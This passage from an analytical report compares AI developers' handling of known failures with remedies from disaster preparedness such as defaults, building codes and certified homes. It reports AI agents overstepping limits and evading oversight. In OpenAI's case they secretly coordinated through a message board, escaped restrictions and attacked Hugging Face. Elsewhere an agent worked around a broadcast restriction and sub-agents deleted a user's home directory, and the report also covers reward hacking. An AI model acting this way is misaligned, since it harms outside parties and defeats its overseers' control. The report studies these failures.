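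| 19–21 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to link its agents to Hugging Face the next day, and it told the public on 21 July |

Responders had identified the message board by 27 June, yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July its existence and significance were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. Those leaders treated the damaged service as a security problem and did not fully understand that agents had been learning for weeks to cooperate and get around restrictions. This is the structural secrecy that Barkett and colleagues describe, and it is better evidence than the resignations they relied on because it shows which information failed to reach whom.

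The early July outage was also a near miss. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found, but still gave agents impossible tasks and a shared service through which they could communicate. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and within two days agents had found another way out. OpenAI had also trained the main model while the first message board was available, so training may have reinforced the behaviour the repairs were supposed to stop.

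OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, though it says this judgement is partly hindsight. That is reasonable, since a large research network presumably produces many alerts, but OpenAI doesn't say how many similar ones were harmless. By 5 July, however, staff had evidence of a successful takeover, which was much more informative than another unusual alert.

*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki in May and used it to collaborate on tasks. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public. If it had published the case promptly, other developers could have looked for the same behaviour, and Hugging Face would have had some warning that agents might use outside services in unexpected ways.

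In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI can reply that this was the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents, and that the agents used previously unknown software flaws. Whether the attack was foreseeable depends partly on what OpenAI had to foresee. It would have been hard to predict that the agents would attack Hugging Face, or the exact route they would take, but after the events of May and June another escape was a realistic possibility.

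The independent investigation cannot settle whether OpenAI should have acted sooner. The investigators received no payment from OpenAI and said they had noted anything it removed that was important to their conclusions. However, they spent only six days at the company, and their investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's response, so the timeline of what staff knew rests on OpenAI's own account. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular training runs caused the misconduct and whether the planned remedies would address it.

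### Which explanation fits

Errors of judgement and poor communication explain more of the record on reward hacking than of the record on prompt injection. Anthropic's staff did not properly follow up a classifier's warnings, OpenAI released GPT-4o without a test for a known risk, and the significance of the message board did not reach the leaders who needed to understand it. These examples show that such failures happen inside AI companies, which analogies with NASA could only suggest. They come from the companies' own accounts of what went wrong, so they don't show how common the failures are.

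They are weaker evidence of normalization of deviance, because they don't show that staff had become more comfortable with cheating after earlier cases did no harm. The advice on 27 June to let the test continue could reflect such a change, but it could also have been a hurried decision by someone who didn't know about the events in May.

Companies stop short of the safest option because checking every training task takes time and less persistent agents do less useful work. Even the best models still cheat occasionally because no complete fix exists. But the lack of a complete fix doesn't explain rates of 50% or 60% when other developers have reached 4% or less, unless the companies with the worst results don't have access to those developers' methods.

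Losses to outsiders explain little of the ordinary cheating in coding products, because paying customers notice it. They explain more of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data, while another company lost control of private code and credentials. An attack on OpenAI's own systems finally triggered its response. That fits the prediction that companies protect themselves better than they protect others, although any company can monitor its own network more easily than someone else's.

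Developers have more control over reward hacking than over prompt injection. They choose the tasks, run the graders and keep records of the attempts, whereas prompt injection comes from outside attackers, who can change methods without the developers' knowledge. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. Finding the unobserved ones before training reinforces them is harder.

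## What surveys and audits show about AI developers and deployers

Public records of prompt injection and reward hacking come mostly from a few large developers. Many other companies build or use AI agents but publish little about how they handle known failures. Researchers have surveyed these companies' managers, audited their disclosures, tested their systems and interviewed their engineers to find out whether the companies act on the risks they know about.

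### Risks that companies recognise and risks they mitigate

The most useful survey asked the same people which AI risks were relevant to their organisation and which ones it was mitigating. The AI Index ran the survey with the consulting firm McKinsey, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the results. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) says that about 500 organisations took part in December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents, none of whom were in China, were responsible for or had expertise in AI governance, risk management or AI investment.

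| Risk | Consider it relevant | Actively mitigate it | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous or unintended actions by a system | 44% | 29% | 15 |
| Explainability (being able to explain an output) | 36% | 23% | 13 |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 51% | 40% | 11 |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 10 |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 10 |
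| Misuse of resources | 27% | 18% | 9 |
| The organisation's reputation | 37% | 29% | 8 |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 8 |
| Environmental impact | 14% | 6% | 8 |
| National security | 12% | 6% | 6 |
| Job displacement | 16% | 11% | 5 |
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 3 |
| Physical safety | 7% | 5% | 2 |
| Political stability | 4% | 3% | 1 |

For most of these risks, a majority of the organisations that recognise the risk say they are acting on it. The gap between recognising a risk and acting on it is widest for autonomous or unintended actions. The survey has no separate category for prompt injection or reward hacking, but both can make an agent do things nobody intended. McKinsey says the gap is especially large for intellectual property and privacy, although in Stanford HAI's figures from the same survey it is larger for unintended actions and explainability.

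The share of organisations that recognise the risk of unintended actions but do not mitigate it may be larger than the 15-point gap. Some organisations may mitigate the risk only because a customer's contract requires it, without considering it relevant themselves.

Some of the gap may be harmless, because a company still considering whether to buy an agent can see unintended actions as relevant but have nothing to mitigate yet. In the same survey, 62% of respondents named security and risk concerns as a main obstacle to using agents at full scale, so some companies seem to be limiting the risk by limiting their use of agents.

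The survey answers could also make companies look more careful than they are, because neither Stanford HAI nor McKinsey defines active mitigation. A company could claim to mitigate inaccuracy whether it tests every new version of a chatbot or only reminds staff to check the chatbot's answers. This may be one reason the gap for inaccuracy is only 3 points.

That gap seems to have shrunk since 2023. FM magazine's *Investing in generative AI is a balance between risk and reward* reports that in 2023, 56% of respondents to McKinsey's yearly survey considered inaccuracy a relevant risk and 32% worked to mitigate it. For cybersecurity the gap was 15 points, not much wider than now. But the 2023 respondents were 1,684 people in a range of roles, while respondents to the newer survey work on AI risk, so they may know about more safeguards and may also want their own work to look good.

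*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest edition of the yearly survey, which 1,719 people answered in May and June 2026. It lists the risks that organisations are mitigating but not the risks they consider relevant, so it can't show a gap between the two. The companies that gain most from AI mitigate more risks than others do, including unauthorised or unintended actions. This is weak evidence against the idea that mitigation is too expensive for a successful business. However, these companies also use more agents, so they have more risks to mitigate, and only 92 respondents worked for one.

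### What agent developers disclose

Auditors can check disclosure more easily than mitigation, because they only need to read what a company has published. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers what was disclosed about 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. It has eight entries per agent on safety and social impact, including guardrails, sandboxing and testing by outsiders. Of these 240 entries, 135 were blank.

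Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and found documentation of outside testing for only three. Seven agents had documented defences against prompt injection and nine had a documented sandbox. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories.

A blank doesn't prove that a measure is missing. HubSpot, which sells a platform for building business agents, had an outside firm test it for security weaknesses but published neither the methods nor the results. Other companies may withhold details of their defences to avoid helping attackers. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents themselves, and only four developers sent substantive comments on their entries.

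Staufer and colleagues suspect a weak form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish broad safety principles but hold back the evidence needed to judge the risk. They point out that some companies publish capability results for their agents but no safety results. But only nine of the 30 agents had published capability results, so general secrecy may explain much of the lack of safety results.

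Several companies often share control of one agent, which is another reason for the blanks. Most of the 30 agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The model's developer may publish tests of the model while the agent's developer publishes nothing about the agent. Only four agents had their own system card. Platforms for building agents often leave the guardrails to their customers, and agents for businesses had the most blanks, at 66%.

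The index has no obvious commercial sponsor. The MATS research programme supported the work and paid stipends to two of the researchers.

### Grades for the leading developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) judges developers rather than products. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

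The top three companies got their best grades, from B- to B+, for sharing information. They each got a C+ for assessing risks and a D or D+ for preparing to control extreme risks from future systems. These companies seem better at describing and measuring hazards than at planning what to do about them. The comparison is rough because not every expert graded every area.

The institute found no procedure at xAI that ties deployment decisions to whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. If that is right, xAI could discover that a model was dangerous and its own rules would not require it to respond.

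The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has difficulty telling secretive companies from careless ones. Four companies, including all three that failed, did not answer its questionnaire, and answering it is one of the index's indicators. The index also partly reflects the institute's own views. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable.

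### What companies do after a test finds a flaw

Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report weaknesses, so these testers can see more directly whether a company fixes the weaknesses it knows about. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* summarises such tests at more than 2,700 organisations. Cobalt's customers had fixed only 38% of the high-risk flaws in their AI applications, a lower share than for any other type of application. For the previous year, SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025) reported that customers fixed 21% of serious flaws in generative AI, compared with 69% of serious flaws overall.

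These records are better evidence than managers' answers because they show whether a company fixed a specific flaw that had been reported to it. They don't show whether the company contained an unfixed flaw in some other way. Cobalt sells these tests and benefits if AI looks dangerous, although it gave the data to the Cyentia Institute for independent analysis. Its customers chose to pay for testing, so companies that never test may do worse.

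Cobalt also used an outside firm's survey of 450 security professionals. Among top executives, 57% believed their organisation consistently fixed flaws by its deadlines, compared with only 15% of the practitioners who do the work. The two groups did not necessarily work for the same companies. But if executives generally have too favourable a view, surveys of senior staff, including McKinsey's, will overstate how much companies mitigate.

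### Why known problems stay open

Some companies say they can't fix the problem. In the McKinsey survey, 38% of respondents named technical limitations as a main obstacle to responsible AI measures. Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, blames the low repair rate largely on flaws in the models themselves, which customers often cannot fix. Cobalt's *State of LLM Application Security Report* found that customers took only 19 days on average to fix the serious flaws they did fix, and concluded that they were fixing the easiest ones. The average excludes flaws that are still open, so it doesn't show that customers respond quickly in general.

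A model's developer may be able to fix a flaw that a customer can't. ITPro's *Cyber professionals call for a 'strategic pause' on AI adoption* reports that customers rely on outside providers, some of which may not treat these flaws as urgent. In such cases the obstacle may be an externality, meaning that the provider doesn't bear the full harm of the flaw. Customers can still use containment, and Ollmann advises them to block access to their data.

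One engineer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of agents that write software, said that everyone knew the danger, but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". Others described serious failures. One agent spent nearly an hour finding a way around a restriction on broadcasting messages. In another system, thousands of sub-agents lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. The first engineer's team knew about the risk, so they would have learned nothing new from a warning. But the remark also suggests that nobody had compared the time saved with the likely damage.

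Teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) also put quality and correctness ahead of security. They relied on system design for protection, for example by letting an agent read records but not change them. This limits the harm an agent can do, with little loss of usefulness if the job only requires reading. However, 69% of the agents in the accompanying survey retrieved confidential data, and a read-only agent can leak what it reads if it has any way to send it out.

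Respondents to the McKinsey survey cited a lack of knowledge and training more often than any other obstacle (59%). Cost could explain this, since training is expensive and 48% also cited limited budgets or resources. Companies may also be overlooking inexpensive safeguards. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), developers who used AI coding assistants without guidance from their employers invented their own precautions, such as restricting the assistant's permissions and reviewing its changes one at a time. These precautions worked when developers used them, but less experienced developers mostly did not use them.

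Problems may also go unfixed when no one is clearly responsible for them. In the McKinsey survey, 5% of organisations had no department mainly responsible for AI governance. They averaged 1.8 on McKinsey's four-level scale of responsible AI practice, compared with 2.6 for those that gave the job to AI governance specialists or to audit and ethics teams. But the group with no department in charge had only about 25 organisations, and a company that takes AI risks seriously may both put a department in charge and adopt more safeguards. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 red-teamers and found that resistance and inertia inside organisations made red-teaming less effective.

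Few practitioners say they leave a problem open because nothing has gone wrong so far, but many could have this reason. In the McKinsey survey, 87% of organisations reported no AI incidents. The survey defined an incident as an event that caused harm, so a hijacked agent that did no damage would not count. In Cobalt's survey, one in five organisations reported a security incident involving language models in the past year. Another 18% were unsure whether they had had one, so the lack of a known incident is poor evidence that their systems are safe.

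Practitioners don't say they leave risks unmitigated because someone else would bear the loss, but McKinsey's list of obstacles doesn't include that answer, and few managers would want to give it. Comparing the risks organisations recognise with those they mitigate tests this explanation indirectly. For every 100 organisations that consider inaccuracy relevant, 96 mitigate it. The figure is 73 for fairness and 43 for environmental impact, two risks where outsiders bear much of the harm. This fits the externality explanation, but the figure for an organisation's own reputation is 78, not much higher than for fairness. Technical difficulty could also explain part of the pattern, because staff can check a chatbot's answer more easily than they can remove bias from a model.

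## What changed disaster preparedness: defaults, mandates and certification

Managers who recognise an AI risk do not always act on it, just as homeowners who know they live on a flood plain do not always protect their homes. Researchers have tested ways to get people to act on natural hazards, and in some cases a real fire or hurricane later showed how well those methods worked. The tests also help explain why people fail to act. If people buy protection once it becomes the default, and its price has not changed, then something other than price had been stopping them.

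### Restating the risk

Providing information is usually the cheapest remedy, so any other remedy should at least work better. Information has a poor record. Kunreuther and colleagues cite a 1974 survey in which 12% of more than 1,000 homeowners in earthquake-prone parts of California had taken any protective measures. By 1989 the public was more aware of the hazard, but in a survey of 3,500 homeowners in four Californian counties, only 5–9% reported taking any.

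The problem might be how the information describes the risk. In research on seat belts, people were more willing to wear one when told they had a one-in-three chance of an accident over 50 years of driving than when told the chance was 1 in 100,000 per trip. Flood risk can also be given over a longer period, so that a 1% yearly chance becomes about 26% over 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰). *Default options and insurance demand* (Robinson, Botzen and colleagues, 2021) reports that Chaudhry and colleagues proposed this to increase demand for flood insurance.

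Bradt (2019), in *Comparing the Effects of Behaviorally-Informed Interventions on Flood Insurance Demand*, tested the 30-year figure on 320 people recruited online. They imagined owning a $300,000 house on the coast with a 1% yearly chance of a flood that would do $75,000 of damage, which is an average loss of $62.50 a month. Bradt then asked how much they would pay for insurance:

| What participants saw | Effect on what they would pay per month |
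|---|---|
| The yearly risk only | None (average offer $58.30) |
| The yearly risk and the 26% chance over 30 years | No clear difference |
| Both figures, photographs of floods, climate projections and a reminder of the 2017 hurricanes | About $12.50 more |
| A short lesson on reading 1% as 1 in 100 | About $11 less, on weaker evidence |

The 30-year figure did little by itself. The photographs and reminders may have worked by making people more concerned about the flood, because their effect shrank and was no longer statistically clear once Bradt controlled for how strongly the described risk motivated people. Bradt suspects the lesson backfired by drawing attention to how small the yearly risk was, which would encourage people to treat it as zero.

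This was a fairly weak test of the 30-year figure, though. People who saw only the yearly risk already offered to pay close to the average loss, so they were not neglecting the risk that the 30-year figure was meant to highlight. Each group had only about 80 people, too few to detect a small effect. Nobody spent real money, and people answered straight after seeing the photographs. Flood insurance take-up rises after a real flood and then falls back, so the effect of a photograph may not last until the next premium is due.

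### Automatic enrolment

One test involved real customers of The Flood Insurance Agency, a private American insurer. The company sold an add-on called FloodReady, which cost $35 a year and paid up to $10,000 towards rebuilding a flooded house with water-resistant materials. Some customers had to ask for the add-on, while others got it automatically unless they declined. The price and the product were the same for both groups.

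Whether the insurer enrolled customers automatically depended on where they lived and when they applied between June 2019 and February 2020, not on random assignment (Conell-Price, 2021, *Encouraging Resiliency With Auto-Enrollment in Supplemental Flood Insurance Coverage*). Comparing regions would mix the effect of the default with other differences between their residents, and comparing dates would mix it with anything else that had changed. The study therefore also used sales from April 2018 to April 2019, when everyone had to opt in. For example, if purchases rose by 22 percentage points in a region that switched to automatic enrolment and by 2 points in one that did not, the estimated effect of the default would be 20 points.

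This method would still give a wrong estimate if something else had increased demand in one region just as the default changed. That seems unlikely, because the two regions had bought the add-on at similar rates beforehand and purchases jumped when the default changed. *Encouraging resiliency through autoenrollment in supplemental flood insurance coverage* (Conell-Price, Kousky and Kunreuther, 2022) estimates that automatic enrolment raised purchases from 12% to 32%, compared with 12% to 35% in Conell-Price's early summary.

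Out of every 100 customers, about 12 would have bought the add-on anyway, 20 bought it because of the default, and 68 turned it down. Inertia can explain the 20 but not the 68, because declining required action. Those who declined may have been wrong. For a customer with a 1-in-100 yearly chance of a flood that uses the full $10,000, the add-on pays out $100 a year on average for a $35 premium, though this is a bargain only if the customer thinks the better materials are worth what they cost.

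These customers were also already buying flood insurance. The result therefore says little about the larger problem of people who have none.

Robinson and colleagues tested how defaults affect whether people insure against floods at all, in a survey experiment with 1,187 homeowners, half in the Netherlands and half in the United Kingdom. Some were offered an insurance policy to which they could add flood cover, and others a policy from which they could remove it. In the Netherlands, including the cover by default made people 17–18 percentage points more likely to insure. In the UK it made no overall difference, although it increased insurance among particularly risk-averse people and among those who had neither experienced a flood nor bought flood insurance.

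Robinson and colleagues conclude that defaults work best on people who have not yet formed an opinion. Floods are rare in the Netherlands, and only 2% of the Dutch participants said they had flood insurance. Britain had had several damaging floods in the previous decade. Earlier research fits this explanation. In a repeated health insurance experiment, the default's effect disappeared in later rounds. In another study, a default did not influence environmental economists' decisions about whether to offset their carbon emissions.

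However, many of the British participants probably had more insurance than they realised. About 95% of British homeowners have flood cover, but only 39% of those in the survey said they did. Insurers include it in standard home policies, and mortgage lenders require it. People are unlikely to have learned much about flood insurance from buying it without noticing. But these figures also suggest that including the cover in a policy people buy anyway can protect them even if they don't know they have it, although the lenders' requirement is part of the reason so many are covered.

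Improving an insurance plan may increase uptake more than changing the default. *The Impact of a Government Risk Pool and an Opt-Out Framing* (Kunreuther, Conell-Price and colleagues, 2021) describes an online experiment that offered homeowners in Quebec and British Columbia different kinds of earthquake insurance. Having to opt out made people more than 1.6 times as likely to buy as having to opt in. Replacing the existing private plan with a pool in which government and insurers shared the risk made them about 2.5 times as likely to buy. The larger effect of the plan suggests that inertia was not the main reason Canadians went without insurance.

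### Building codes

California began tightening its building rules after a fire in the Oakland hills killed 25 people in 1991. From 1995 it required fire-resistant roofs on new homes in regulated areas, and in 2008 it added rules for walls, vents, windows and decks. To get the top grade, a roofing material must go 90 minutes without catching fire while a foot-wide piece of burning wood lies on it in a strong wind.

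*Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2026), published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, reports that building codes helped protect both the homes built under them and neighbouring homes. The study used data on American homes exposed to wildfires since 2000. Newer houses may stand in more dangerous places than older ones, so simply comparing survival rates could be misleading. Baylis and Boomhower therefore compared homes of different ages on the same street in the same fire, which should have faced almost identical flames and winds.

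An earlier version, *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (2021), put the effect at 16 percentage points, a 40% reduction. This implies that a fire destroying 40% of homes built in 1990 would destroy about 24% of those built in 2008 or later.

Survival improved abruptly for homes built just after the rules changed, but not in parts of California without the rules or in other states. If newer homes survived better only because they were in better condition, survival should have improved gradually with the year of construction, and in every state. Several of the other states had programmes that encouraged owners to protect their homes voluntarily. These programmes evidently did not make new homes much safer than old ones, though this comparison would miss any benefit that was equal for both.

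A home was also about 2.5 percentage points less likely to burn down if a neighbour within 10 metres had built to the code. An owner with two neighbours that close who builds to the code therefore lowers their combined risk by about 5 points, and the risk to the owner's own home by 16. Nearly a quarter of the benefit goes to other people, which is a reason for a mandate even if every owner judges the risk perfectly.

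The same protection can be worth requiring in a new house but not in an old one. Suppose a house would cost $400,000 to rebuild and has a 1-in-200 yearly chance of being in a wildfire. Cutting its chance of destruction in a fire by 16 percentage points saves $320 a year on average, which over 30 years at a 5% discount rate is worth about $4,900 today. Including the benefit to two close neighbours raises the total to about $6,500. That justifies spending an extra $3,000 on better materials during construction. Spending $30,000 to replace a sound roof, walls and windows is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a wildfire is at least 1 in 33, or 1 in 43 if the neighbours' benefit counts.

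Using real costs, Baylis and Boomhower similarly find that full retrofits pay off only where the wildfire hazard is extreme, while rules for new homes can also be justified where it is moderate. For existing homes, cheaper partial improvements may be a better investment. According to *Wildfire risk and home prices* (2026), Californian homes built under the codes sell for 1.4–2.5% more than older ones, which roughly covers the cost of basic fire protections.

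California officials also enforced the state's rules mainly when somebody built a new house, even though some rules covered existing homes. Owners who replaced more than half of a roof in one year had to use fire-resistant materials, and owners of existing homes had to clear nearby vegetation.

Hurricane claims in Florida also suggest that stricter building standards reduce damage, but this evidence is weaker. Kunreuther and colleagues report one insurer's claims in Charlotte County after Hurricane Charley in 2004. Owners filed claims on 42% of homes built before 1996 and 17% of homes built under the stricter wind standards that followed, and the claims on newer homes were smaller. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the standards from that of newer roofs, or account for the homes' locations. Baylis and Boomhower note that two other studies of hurricane codes reached conflicting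 results.

Unlike insurance, building codes keep houses protected after public alarm has passed. California acted while the public was alarmed by the Oakland fire, and Florida did the same after Hurricane Andrew. Mistaken rules also last, and Baylis and Boomhower warn that a regulator who misjudges the hazard can force people to pay for protection they would sensibly have declined.

### Compulsory flood insurance

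The United States has also tried making people buy insurance. Few homeowners joined the federal flood programme in its first five years, so in 1973 Congress made cover compulsory for some of them. The rule applies to owners of property in mapped zones with at least a 1% yearly chance of flooding, if they have a loan from a federally backed or regulated lender (Kunreuther, 2018, *Reauthorizing the National Flood Insurance Program*).

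Bradt reports that only about 49% of households in high-risk areas have flood insurance and describes the mandate as poorly enforced. Kousky, Lingle and colleagues (2023) report in *Moving the Needle on Closing the Flood Insurance Gap* that fewer than 25% of the buildings flooded by Hurricanes Harvey, Sandy and Irma had flood insurance.

Neither figure measures how many people broke the rule, because the rule doesn't cover owners without a mortgage or those outside the mapped zones, where a large hurricane can also cause floods. Even perfect enforcement would leave these owners free to go without insurance. To measure compliance, a researcher would need to match lenders' records with insurance policies.

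An insurance mandate is also harder to enforce than a building code. An inspector can check a roof once, during construction, but an owner can let a policy lapse in any later year, so somebody has to keep checking.

The federal flood insurance programme recently began to base premiums more closely on each property's risk. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Study Finds FEMA's New Flood Insurance Pricing Is Improving Risk Signals* (2025) describes research showing that the resulting price increases substantially reduced the number of policies, especially in lower-income communities. Kunreuther and colleagues had proposed limiting this problem by charging everyone a premium that reflects the risk and giving poorer households vouchers funded by general taxation.

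### Certified homes in Hurricane Sally

The Insurance Institute for Business and Home Safety (IBHS), an American non-profit, certifies homes as FORTIFIED if they meet its voluntary standard for resisting wind and rain. The Roof level requires stronger fastenings and a sealed roof deck, so that rain stays out even if the shingles blow off. The Gold level also requires stronger doors and windows, and connections that tie the roof, walls and foundation together. A trained evaluator inspects the work, and IBHS checks the evaluator's evidence before issuing a certificate.

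In September 2020, Hurricane Sally struck a part of Alabama with thousands of certified homes. The Alabama Department of Insurance's *Performance of IBHS FORTIFIED Home Construction in Hurricane Sally* (2025) examined 40,195 insurance policies there and found that certified homes had 55–74% fewer claims than conventional ones, depending on the certification level and the method of comparison.

The most careful comparison left out damage from falling trees, which the standard is not meant to prevent, and matched each home with the nearest conventional one within a quarter of a mile. The researchers did the same for homes covered by local building codes with nearly identical requirements but no FORTIFIED certificate:

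| Type of home | Homes with a claim | Nearest conventional homes with a claim | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified Roof | 4.8% | 17.8% | 73% |
| Roof built to a similar code | 11.9% | 17.9% | 34% |
| Certified Gold | 5.6% | 23.8% | 76% |
| Gold built to a similar code | 5.9% | 17.4% | 66% |

Certification therefore seems to matter for roofs but much less for Gold homes. Uncertified Gold homes had a larger reduction in average claim size than certified ones, but this result is less certain because there were only 460 uncertified Gold homes.

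The researchers attribute the difference between the two kinds of roof to inspection, because local officials may not see every detail of the work. The timing of inspections could explain why Gold homes did not show the same difference. The local Gold codes applied only to new houses, whereas the Roof codes also covered replacement roofs, which officials may check less thoroughly. Analyzing new and replacement roofs separately would test this explanation.

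Another possible explanation is that people who pay for a certificate also choose better builders and maintain their homes more carefully. Matching homes by location doesn't control for this or for the age of the roof. Certified homes were at most about ten years old or had fairly new roofs, while many conventional homes probably had older ones. The comparison with code-built roofs is more informative because those were fairly new too. It suggests that age cannot explain the whole 73% reduction, but it doesn't rule out the effect of more careful owners.

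It is unclear whether the seal itself persuades people to strengthen their homes, because Alabama also gives them financial incentives to do so. Insurers there must take 20–50% off the wind part of the premium for a certified home. The state also gives grants of up to $10,000 towards a certified roof, which costs about $13,000 on average in the grant programme.

These incentives greatly affect an owner's costs. Wind accounts for about 80% of the premium on the coast, according to *Estimating the Effects of Wind Loss Mitigation on Home Value*. On the average conventional premium in the Sally study, $2,135, a new certified roof would save about $600 a year for five years and $340 a year after that. An owner with a full grant pays $3,000 and recovers it in about five years, while an owner without a grant needs more than 30 years to recover the $13,000, unless the house needed a new roof anyway.

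Discounts alone seem to have done little at first. They began in 2009, but by 2014 only 333 homes were certified, according to figures in Powell (2025), *Resilience in Alabama*. The state issued its first grants in 2016, and by 2024 there were 52,805 certified homes. Grants can't explain all of this growth, because the number of certified homes had already quadrupled in 2015, and grants paid for only about one in six. The Alabama Department of Insurance thinks the grants also helped indirectly, by giving contractors and inspectors a reason to learn the standard.

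Local codes may also have contributed. Eleven local governments on the Alabama coast adopted similar requirements in 2012. Once a builder has to meet such a code, earning the certificate costs little extra.

Aoun Angueira (2025) reports in *Alabama study reveals hurricane resilience programs are paying off for homeowners* that 32 states have certified homes, but about two thirds of those homes are in Alabama, the only state with compulsory minimum discounts. The seal alone has evidently persuaded few owners elsewhere, although some of them face less danger from hurricanes.

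Certification can still strengthen the other incentives, because insurers and buyers can't otherwise tell how a builder fastened a roof. The Alabama study cites research finding that buyers pay 7% more for a certified house than for an otherwise identical one, while building a new house to the Gold standard costs 0.5–3% more. If those estimates are right, builders can profit from making houses safer and having them certified.

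### Ranking the interventions

Building codes for new homes come first, because they combine a large effect with the strongest evidence:

| Intervention | Effect | Strength of the evidence | Conditions it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes for new homes | 40% lower chance of destruction in a wildfire | Strong: same street and fire, with comparison areas | A proven measure, and an inspection before anyone moves in |
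| Certified roofs | 73% fewer claims than nearby homes | Moderate: no allowance for roof age or careful owners | Independent inspection, supported by discounts and grants |
| Automatic enrolment | 20 points more customers bought an add-on | Moderate to strong: real purchases, but not randomised | A low price, and customers already making a purchase |
| A public-private insurance pool | About 2.5 times as likely to buy | Moderate: an online experiment | A government willing to share the risk |
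| Compulsory flood insurance | Unknown: about half of households in high-risk areas have cover | Weak: no comparison group | Repeated checks, and premiums people can afford |
| A 30-year risk figure | No clear effect alone | Weak: a small test with imaginary purchases | Possibly vivid images and recent examples |

The effects are hard to compare directly because some studies measured damage and others measured purchases. Suppose a measure cuts a home's expected damage by 40%, and no home in a town has it yet. A default that leads 20% of owners to adopt it reduces the town's expected damage by 8% almost immediately. A code that applies only to new homes takes ten years to achieve the same reduction if new homes replace 2% of the old ones each year. But after 30 years the code has reduced expected damage by 24%, while the default's effect may have shrunk if owners have to renew their protection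 every year.

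## Defaults, deadlines and certificates in software and AI

Evidence from software security is more relevant to AI than evidence about protecting houses from wildfires, because attackers, unlike wildfires, adapt to new safeguards. Organisations also leave known software flaws unpatched for months after the maker has released a fix. Google and the American and British governments have each tried a type of remedy that disaster researchers tested.

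### Google's automatic enrolment

Two-step verification requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a tap on the user's phone. Google offered it free, but many people never turned it on. In 2021 Google began turning it on for them. Kim (2022) reports in *Making you safer with 2SV* that Google enrolled more than 150 million people this way and required the feature for over 2 million YouTube creators. Compromised accounts fell by 50% among these users.

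SC Magazine reports a different comparison, in which enrolled accounts were half as likely to be compromised as unenrolled ones. If Google started with people who already had a phone number on their account, those people may already have been more careful than others. Comparing the same accounts before and after enrolment avoids this problem but includes the effect of anything else Google changed at the time. Google could have separated these effects by enrolling people in random order, but Kim doesn't explain how Google chose them.

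A large effect is still plausible, because a thief who has only the password can no longer log in. The feature was free, so price can't explain why people had not used it, but inertia and inconvenience can. Kim also points out that a Gmail account often gives access to the user's bank and shopping accounts. The safeguard Google adopted therefore prevents losses for other companies as well as its own users.

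### Deadlines for fixing known flaws

In November 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to fix every flaw in a new catalogue by a set date. Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley explain in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* that a flaw enters the catalogue only if it has a CVE number, there is credible evidence that attackers are using it, and an effective mitigation exists. The order therefore covered only flaws that agencies had a way to mitigate.

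*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used internet scans of more than a million organisations by the security company Bitsight. Half of the listed flaws were gone within 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Listed flaws were more serious, which explains part of the gap, but organisations still fixed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast when they were listed. Listing made almost no difference for medium-severity flaws.

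This doesn't isolate the effect of the deadlines, because most of these organisations didn't have to meet them. They may have acted because they learned from the list which flaws attackers were using. Comparing federal agencies with other organisations is more informative, since both could read the same list. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies met it 53.6% of the time and other organisations 34.2%. Across all deadlines, the average difference was about 15 percentage points.

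Agencies might have been faster even before the order, so it helps to know how much each group improved. Goldstein and colleagues report that the share of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% at state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service but did not have to obey the order. If agencies would otherwise have improved by 31% too, the order cut the share that would have remained by 59%. This estimate is rough because CISA was judging its own programme and gave no starting levels.

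The order worked without fines. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. A private company might respond less to such a deadline because it doesn't answer to the government in the same way.

Even a good list of flaws doesn't give organisations more time to fix them. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports Verizon figures on more than 13,000 organisations. They fully fixed 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% in 2024, while the median number each had to fix rose from 11 to 16. Multiplying these figures gives about four fixed flaws per organisation in both years. This calculation mixes a median with an overall share, but it suggests that organisations had a fairly fixed capacity for repairs and did not simply become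 more careless.

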